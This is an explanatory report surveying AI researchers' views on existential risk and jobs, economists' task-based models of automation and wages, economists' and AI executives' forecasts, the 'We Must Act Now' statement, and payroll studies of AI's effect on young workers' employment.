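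Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Karanam added that sorting the answers involved subjective judgment. Few respondents who named misuse said what kind they meant. Some may have meant fake reviews and others engineered viruses, but both answers would get the same code.

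Researchers' worries also varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Fifty-one percent agreed that it is, and 24 percent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their worry and 2 percent named hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent.

### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organization behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity.

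Some of the people Grace's team invited had similar complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer" and that some required people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Participants did have to assume this when they rated the long-run effects of such machines. But the three extinction questions did not require this assumption and produced similar medians, so the assumption probably made little difference.

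Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and said such vague notions are a smokescreen that hides more urgent problems. Grace replied that the existence of other concerns is no reason never to ask about this one.

Grace defends the survey in more detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so people alarmed about extinction had no obvious reason to be likelier to sign up. The team paid participants $50 to attract people without strong views. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because they disliked it. Participants who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

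That last result is good evidence that activists did not produce the headline figure. It also gives some support to Dietterich's doubt that most participants had analyzed the risk carefully, since people who could barely remember thinking about the subject still gave a probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Participants in Grace's survey who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. They may have been alarmed by something they learned, or they may have read about the subject because they were already alarmed.

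Wording strongly affected some of the answers, including those about work. Participants' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but note that the question about occupations followed several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Neither date alone represents the experts' view of when AI will be able to replace workers.

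Grace also acknowledges that it is unclear which disasters participants had in mind. The extinction questions also cover severe disempowerment, and some participants wrote that they were thinking of outcomes other than extinction. Grace adds that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues than about human extinction, similar to what the London team found.

Grace's criticism of the London survey is mostly about who answered. She says its response rate was 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for her own survey, and that the London team did not report any efforts to reduce or measure the bias this could cause. The London paper gives a rate of 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, because 7.6 percent of those invited (7,595 people) started the survey and the team used responses from about 4 percent (4,260 people). Grace's 15 percent counts everyone who answered anything,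 so 7.6 percent is the fairer comparison. She also objects that the team threw out a fifth of the completed surveys. According to the 2026 paper, the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent form.

### Who answers, and when

When more than four in five people ignore a survey invitation, sample size matters less than whether those people would have answered differently. By a rough calculation, the true share behind the London figure of 3.4 percent would be about 6.6 percent if people who most fear extinction were half as likely as others to respond, and about 1.7 percent if they were twice as likely. They would be a small minority in either case.

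Asking a different group of people changes the numbers far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, and their mean was 50.5 percent, compared with a mean of 16.2 percent among Grace's participants. The wording and answer format differed a little, and the audience answered more than two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that these people had chosen to attend.

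People who think fear of extinction distracts from other problems may also be somewhat underrepresented in surveys about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, one of the Stochastic Parrots authors, complained that Grace's team had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, whose participants might have had other priorities. For a 2024 round of the survey, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 answered, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems.

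Both data sets are old for this subject. The London team finished before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Grace's answers are older, and in October 2025 the results of the 2024 round were still "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used human researchers' answers from 2023 when it compared their estimates with those of 241 AI models.

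For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years on a single scale, so social concerns can be compared directly with fears about dangerous AI.

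Both kinds of risk were among the five with the highest expected severity. Dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers tied for first. The other three were weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical countermeasures, they put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent for each of five risks, including the centralization of power and "inequality and unemployment".

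"Catastrophe" has a much lower threshold here than in Grace's questions. It could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than 1 percent of what American workers earn in a year. A wave of layoffs could reach that sum without threatening civilization, so the percentages can't be treated as an update of the 5 percent from 2023. They do show that a recent panel of experts considered unemployment and concentrated power serious enough to list alongside AI-assisted weapons.

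### Researchers compared with the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison with the public. In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Thirty-nine percent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64 percent of the public. Twenty-five percent of the experts were extremely or very concerned about job loss, as were 56 percent of the public.

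The experts and the public hardly differed on information and elections. Seventy percent of the experts and 66 percent of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Only about one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Experts share the public's worry about false information, a fault they can observe in the systems they work on, but they are less worried about employment, which depends on employers, wages and demand as well as on technology. They may be less worried about jobs because they have a better sense of what AI can't do. Their own position may also play a part, since 76 percent expected AI to benefit them personally. The 39 percent figure describes only the experts who replied, because there is no reliable census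 of AI experts that Pew could have used to correct the sample.

The experts' views also differed by gender and employer. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of the women. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. In the London survey, though, researchers at companies were slightly more likely than others to name jobs as their main worry (9 percent versus 7 percent).

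British comparisons are similar. In the London team's survey, 9 percent of respondents thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an official survey from 2023. Yet both groups picked the same three harms most often from the closed list. The researchers came from 92 countries, so the comparison is loose, although the team found no substantial differences when it looked at the British researchers separately.

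In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, about 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, nearly twice the share among the public (21 percent). Another 21 percent of the scientists were mainly positive, compared with 4 percent of the public. Members of the public were more likely to be skeptical or to have no clear view. In Grace's survey, 68 percent of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

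### Scientists as workers

Scientists in these surveys mostly judged how AI would affect other people, but by the autumn of 2026 mathematicians had to think about their own jobs. Grace's participants had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. In May 2026, however, a language model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, and in early October OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts on open problems. According to a Chinese news article, DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, after it had been open for 167 years.

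Shortly before the last two of these events, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed other young mathematicians about AI. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85 percent of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Of these, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 percent expected AI to make it harder for them to get an academic post.

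Personal worry is much higher here than in polls of workers in general, where around three in ten fear for their own jobs. The questions and recruitment differ, though. This survey spread through department mailing lists, word of mouth and group chats, so people upset about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check and not a rigorous study. The question about staying in mathematics did not cover causes, and a smaller chance of staying could mean a drop from 90 to 85 percent or a decision to leave. However, nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, so the mood may have worsened since.

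Many respondents apparently used AI because they felt they had to. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used it for research did not enjoy doing so, and that 62 percent of subscribers paid at least part of the cost themselves. In written comments, some feared that hiring committees would expect dozens of papers, and that jobs would then go to whoever could afford the best models. One wrote that $2,000 worth of AI use would look cheap to an administrator next to a postdoc's salary of $40,000. Unequal access to computing power was one of the worries that AI's supporters and critics in the survey agreed on most.

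Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), who work in the same MIT department, are more hopeful. In *Mathematics of the Future*, they argue that AI will change what mathematicians do without making them obsolete. They say the work will shift from being first to prove a theorem to understanding, explaining and connecting what machines produce. They want universities to consider talks, discussion and mentoring as well as papers when hiring. If universities did so, this would address the fear about hiring committees. It would do less for respondents who wrote that they enjoyed working out proofs and might leave if the job became mostly directing an AI.

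The respondents disagreed about what would happen to academic jobs. One thought it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians, because somebody has to keep up with its results. Another said that worries about academic jobs were much the same as worries about society in general, and that the broader worries mattered more. A third was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed that the work could make a difference.

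## Economists' models, forecasts and joint statement

Economists who study automation often use a model that Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, developed in the 2010s. It divides production into tasks, each done by a person or a machine. The model explains why automation sometimes raises wages and sometimes lowers them.

### How automation affects wages

In *displacement*, a machine takes over a task and the money that used to pay a worker goes to the machine's owner. By itself, this reduces the demand for workers and the *labor share*, the part of all income that goes to workers as pay. But automation also lowers the employer's costs, so the product gets cheaper. Customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else, and firms need more people for the tasks machines can't do. This *productivity effect* pushes wages up.

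Suppose that production consists of 100 tasks, that buyers spend the same amount on each, and that people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60 percent of all income. If machines take over six of these tasks, the labor share falls to 54 percent. If this raises output by 20 percent, total pay still rises by 8 percent. If it raises output by only 2 percent, total pay falls by about 8 percent. Workers therefore have most to fear from automation that saves little, such as a phone menu that costs slightly less than a receptionist and works no better.

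*Reinstatement*, the creation of new tasks at which people are better than machines, works in the other direction. These tasks always raise both the labor share and the demand for labor, as Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain in *Automation and New Tasks*. From industry data, they concluded that American employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades, well before ChatGPT, because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly.

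A computer simulation, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), gives an idea of how much reinstatement matters. After an AI boom, the labor share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks arise and about 60 percent if new tasks offset automation. The simulation can't predict which will happen, because the rate at which new tasks arise is one of its assumptions. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asked, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" and said he didn't think anyone knew yet.

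### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu put numbers into the task model in a 2024 paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, published in a journal the following year (Acemoglu, 2025). He used Hulten's theorem, which implies that an economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut the cost of a tenth of all work by a fifth, the economy would save about 2 percent.

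Acemoglu started from an estimate that about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI. He assumed that employers could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early studies of generative AI tools suggested average savings of about 14 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a total productivity gain of a little under 0.7 percent over the decade, or about 0.06 percent a year, as he explained in Fortune (2024). American productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947, so AI's contribution would hardly show up in the statistics.

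Progress in AI since 2024 casts doubt on all three numbers. The 20 percent reflects what people thought models of GPT-4's generation could do. In the Fortune article, Acemoglu wrote that doctors would need much more reliable AI, and that language models writing Shakespearean sonnets were gimmicks. Two years later, language models were solving famous open problems in mathematics, so a list of exposed tasks from 2023 is badly out of date. The 23 percent rises as AI gets cheaper to install and run. The 14 percent comes mainly from tools that helped people work faster, and an employer may save much more when AI does the whole task.

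The method multiplies the three numbers, so moderate changes to each have a large combined effect. If half of all tasks were exposed, half of those were worth automating and the average saving was 30 percent, the gain would be 7.5 percent, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes, and the calculation leaves out new kinds of products and faster scientific research.

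The low estimate could still be right about the first few years, because employers adopt technology more slowly than laboratories improve it. In the spring of 2026 Daniel Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, said he didn't think AI had hit the labor market or radically changed corporate productivity yet, but he thought it was coming (quoted in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Oman Observer).

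Acemoglu's estimate measures productivity, and a small productivity gain is not a reason to stop worrying about jobs, though people sometimes cite it as one. If AI displaced people from one task in twenty while output hardly grew, total pay would probably fall unless new tasks arose.

### Models in which AI can do everything

Other economists start by assuming AI that can do every task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs for them. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks near the bottom, and walking over uneven ground ranks much higher, although people find it easy. In their model, machines become able to do more demanding tasks over time. Capital and labor are interchangeable in the tasks machines can do, and only people can do the rest. Production needs every kind of task, so a surplus of one doesn't fully make up for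 a shortage of another.

As long as machines can do only some of the tasks, people are scarce, and additional machines make each person's work more valuable. But automation leaves people fewer and fewer tasks, until there are more workers than those tasks need. The surplus workers then compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. This happens once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor.

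Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor, which puts the threshold at 82 percent of tasks. If investment raised capital to 20 units, the threshold would rise to 95 percent. They describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, in which workers do well as long as investment stays ahead.

| Scenario | What machines become able to do | What happens to wages |
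|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | they rise roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | every task within 20 years | they rise a little, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | every task within 5 years | they collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | they collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

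Once machines can do everything, output equals A(K + L), where A is the general level of productivity, K is capital and L is labor. An extra worker then adds as much output as an extra unit of capital, so the wage stays at A however much people invest. A rough calculation from the paper's starting values puts that almost two-thirds below the initial wage. Meanwhile, output grows by 18 percent a year.

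These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20 and 5 years come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess. The results also change when Korinek and Suh add other features to the model. If society reserved enough work for people, such as being priests and judges, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible. If production depended on minerals or another resource in fixed supply, wages would eventually fall even under business as usual.

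Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) considers the long run, when AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is necessary for the economy to keep growing, and AI eventually does all of it, sometimes alongside people. *Supplementary* work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is valuable but not essential to growth, and people alone continue to do some of it.

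In this model, a person's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. If AI can do an accountant's work for $30 an hour, no employer will pay an accountant $31, however rich the economy becomes. People whose work AI hasn't taken over earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise employers would automate the job. Fortune (2026) emphasized the comforting part of this argument, that much of what people do may not be important enough to automate, but in the model the pay for that work still stops growing.

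As computing power grows and pay does not, labor's share of income falls toward zero, though that might take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all of today's computers and 10¹⁵ or more for each human brain, which would make humanity's combined brainpower several thousand times greater than today's computing power. But the same literature suggests that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

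Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so the rest of the economy must pay them at least that much. The argument holds if workers need only their own labor. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also need machines, and full automation makes these about three times as expensive to rent, so workers could no longer afford to produce as they did before.

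Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land. He replies that AGI would help expand their supply, and that the combined income from wages and those resources would rise in any case. A rise in that combined income could still help people who own land more than those who rent.

In both models, people's incomes come to depend on what they own and much less on their work. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns, which resembles the income for everyone that "The Triple Revolution" proposed in 1964. He has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, though his suggestion of making computing power public hardly favors the company.

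The speed of automation also affects wages. If a shortage of computing power slows automation, wages in each occupation adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful and employers are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly reduce an occupation's pay, while workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large but temporary premiums.

### The lump-of-labor objection

A standard objection among economists is that predictions of mass job loss rest on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so that anything a machine does leaves less for everyone else. History supports this objection. According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018, and 74 percent of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. In Semafor's *AI is not yet driving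 US job losses* (2026), the economist Noah Smith similarly suggests that AI could create at least as many jobs as it destroys.

However, nobody knows very precisely how fast new work appears. In Autor's data, the share of work in job titles added during the previous decade rose from 3.8 percent in 1990 to 11.4 percent in 2000. In an earlier study by Lin, which used different catalogs of job titles, the share fell from 8.2 to 4.4 percent over the same years.

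Korinek and Suh reply that a new job is usually a new combination of old tasks. Writing prompts for AI became an occupation only recently, but it consists of tasks people did long before chatbots: deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do every task can also do any new job as soon as it appears. Earlier machines could do only some tasks, so displaced workers could move to jobs that required the others.

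This reply doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. In Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, everyone who wants to work does so, and demand can grow without limit. The harm comes through wages. The objection is therefore effective against people who predict permanent mass unemployment while expecting AI to remain limited, but much less so against those who expect AI to do everything.

### What economists expect

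In June 2026, 16 prominent economists, including Acemoglu, Autor and Jason Furman, gave their predictions in The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. In polls that year, between 70 and 79 percent of the American public expected fewer jobs. The newspaper chose the 16 economists, so they are not a representative sample of the profession, but the difference between their views and the public's is large.

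Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran a more systematic survey of economists between October 2025 and February 2026. It also covered employees of AI companies, policy researchers, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). The 69 economists put the chance of moderate AI progress by 2030 at 47 percent and of rapid progress at 14 percent, according to AllMind's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*.

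The economists expected AI to affect labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, more than unemployment. If progress is rapid, they expected participation to fall to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million workers. But their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was between 5 and 6 percent in every scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The unemployment rate counts only jobless people who are looking for work, so if these economists are right, it could look normal while millions of people leave the workforce.

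Over shorter periods, economists expect very little change. In July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab found that 52 percent of its panel expected AI to be at least a mild drag on American employment over the next year, 35 percent expected a net gain and 13 percent expected no effect. But the panel's average forecast had unemployment rising only from 4.29 to 4.38 percent by June 2027, so even those who expected a drag probably expected a small one.

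Macroeconomists on another panel in late 2026 thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). They expected growth to continue, and most often predicted that the recession would start in 2029 or later. People could therefore lose their jobs if investment in AI collapses, as well as if AI becomes able to do their work.

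In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and three colleagues tried to connect such forecasts to the task model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which works out what different rates of AI progress would mean by 2030. Under modest change, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. Under extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. At that rate, a little over two years of growth would make up for labor's smaller share, so total pay could rise even while millions of people earned no wages.

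The team also surveyed American adults, whose median answers matched a middle scenario in which AI reduces cognitive employment by 4 percent. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. The scenarios range from almost no effect to an upheaval within four years, and that range is more informative than any one scenario.

### Forecasts by AI executives

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of job losses, saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Some later accounts, such as one by PureSource News, greatly overstate his forecast by leaving out "entry-level". Even the original is much gloomier than the forecasts of the economists' panels. Its deadline is 2030, so it's too early to call it wrong.

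Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also warned about entry-level jobs. By 2026 he was saying that AI was displacing some workers, but that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He said he was "delighted to be wrong" about the harm to employment, PureSource News reports. Other technology leaders softened their forecasts at about the same time, as public opinion was turning against AI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026).

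The executives may have changed their minds because the predicted losses had not shown up in employment records. They also had commercial reasons for both positions, since warning that AI will replace half of office workers promotes the product's power to investors, and reassurance calms voters and regulators. They know more than outsiders about what their next models will do, but much less about how quickly employers such as insurance companies will reorganize their work.

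Managers who make those decisions have also overestimated the effect. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the next year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Yet 39 percent expected cuts over the following year. They may be overestimating again, or the cuts may just be happening later than expected.

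### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it in *We Must Act Now* (2026). The organizers were the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

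The joint statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It says the change could bring risks such as large-scale job displacement, as well as opportunities such as big gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI now, and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer it "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

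The joint statement uses "may" and "could" throughout and does not forecast that jobs will disappear. As Silicon Canals points out, it gives no estimate of net employment, no timetable and no view of how the gains would be divided. It also names no policies. Like the 2023 extinction statement, it was brief enough for people who disagree about remedies to sign. Axios lists Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, also signed this one, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*.

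The signatures are better evidence of a change of mood among economists than of what will happen. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, had been prominent skeptics about AI, and Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession". But Acemoglu could have signed without expecting AI to transform productivity, because he had long worried that companies would use AI to replace people for little gain, and the statement calls for steering AI toward complementing people.

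Some signatories had a stake in the subject. Ten were affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers*, and both companies' chief economists signed. So did OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, as Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* reports. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organize the statement. These people may know more about what is coming, but their companies also benefit when the world believes AI is about to become radically more powerful. Most of the original signatories had no such affiliation.

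John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the call to action was absurd. He objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. He added that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu replied that the industry's pursuit of AGI is in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that good AI therefore requires a change of direction.

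They disagree partly about whether governments can tell in advance which inventions will complement workers. The task model gives Cochrane some support, because the same software can displace one person and make another more productive, and new tasks are hard to foresee. Korinek responds to the steam-engine comparison by arguing that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". His argument is persuasive if progress is as fast as in his more extreme scenarios, but much less so if it is modest.

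Some proposals require less foresight. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards has called for an overhaul of unemployment insurance and for help with moving costs for people who lose their jobs. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution has suggested incentives for hiring young people and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. Cochrane's objection applies less to insurance, because it pays out only if the losses happen and doesn't require anyone to guess which technology will cause them.

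## What employment records show

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by late 2026 enough time had passed for early job losses to appear in payroll and tax records. Total employment can't show whether AI caused them, because it also changes with interest rates, trade and immigration, so researchers usually compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI before and after the release.

### How the comparison works

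This method is called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a city had 1,000 young call-center agents and 1,000 young care aides in late 2022, and that AI can do much of an agent's work but little of an aide's. By 2026, there are 900 agents and 1,050 aides. If the number of agents would otherwise have grown by 50, as the number of aides did, there are 150 fewer agents than there would have been. A researcher using this method would attribute that entire shortfall to AI.

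The method is correct only if the two occupations would have grown equally without AI. If call centers moved 80 jobs abroad during the same years, it would attribute those losses to AI too. People who switch occupations also distort the result. Someone who can't find work as an agent and becomes an aide counts twice, as a missing agent and as an extra aide, even though they have a job.

Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before 2022, and whether the gap persists among jobs that are similar in other ways. These checks can make a rival explanation less likely, but they can't rule out every difference between the groups.

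### Young workers in the United States

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much language models could help with each task.

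Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10 percent in the other three groups. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 workers for every 100 at the start). In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

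Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the records show no widespread job displacement.

The young workers' shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Polls that ask employees whether they fear for their own jobs would therefore miss many of the people affected, who were never hired. Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some of the highest-paid exposed jobs.

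How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand a task over to its Claude models or work on it with them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not where they mostly use Claude as an assistant. This may be because AI can replace the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, but not the judgment people acquire on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence for this only suggestive, and don't claim that their study measures how many jobs AI has eliminated.

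The 19 percent may not apply to the whole country. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. When the researchers made a similar comparison with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The 2-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

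The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Nationally, young people's employment in exposed office jobs has probably fallen behind that in less exposed jobs, but the size of the gap across all industries is uncertain.

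On a consistent measure, the shortfall grew by four points in about a year. The new figure of 19 percent is not comparable with the headline declines of 13 and then 16 percent in earlier versions of the study. Those came from a different calculation, which compared jobs within the same firm and proved sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

### Studies that find little

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers to find out which workers and employers used AI. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round, in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official records of monthly pay and hours, then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't.

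They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This was also true of daily chatbot users and of those who reported large productivity gains. Most users said they spent the saved time on other parts of their job. About 17 percent of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, which is a small example of the reinstatement that economists' models describe.

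Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young Danes in exposed occupations had fallen, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, the employers using them should have cut junior hiring more. The finding is therefore strong evidence against attributing the whole decline to AI.

The Danish evidence has limits too. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where employers did not promote them, so the comparison is between workplaces with more chatbot use and workplaces with less. Employers might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have adopted any. The records end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out long office tasks on their own. By then a sizable gap had already opened in the United States. If the United States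 resembles Denmark, something other than AI adoption probably caused much of that early gap, but AI could still have caused it to widen since.

The Budget Lab at Yale, working with the Brookings Institution, looked for disruption across the American economy. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes its first report, which covers the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI remained steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not grown. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after computers or the internet arrived, but it had begun to change faster before ChatGPT's release.

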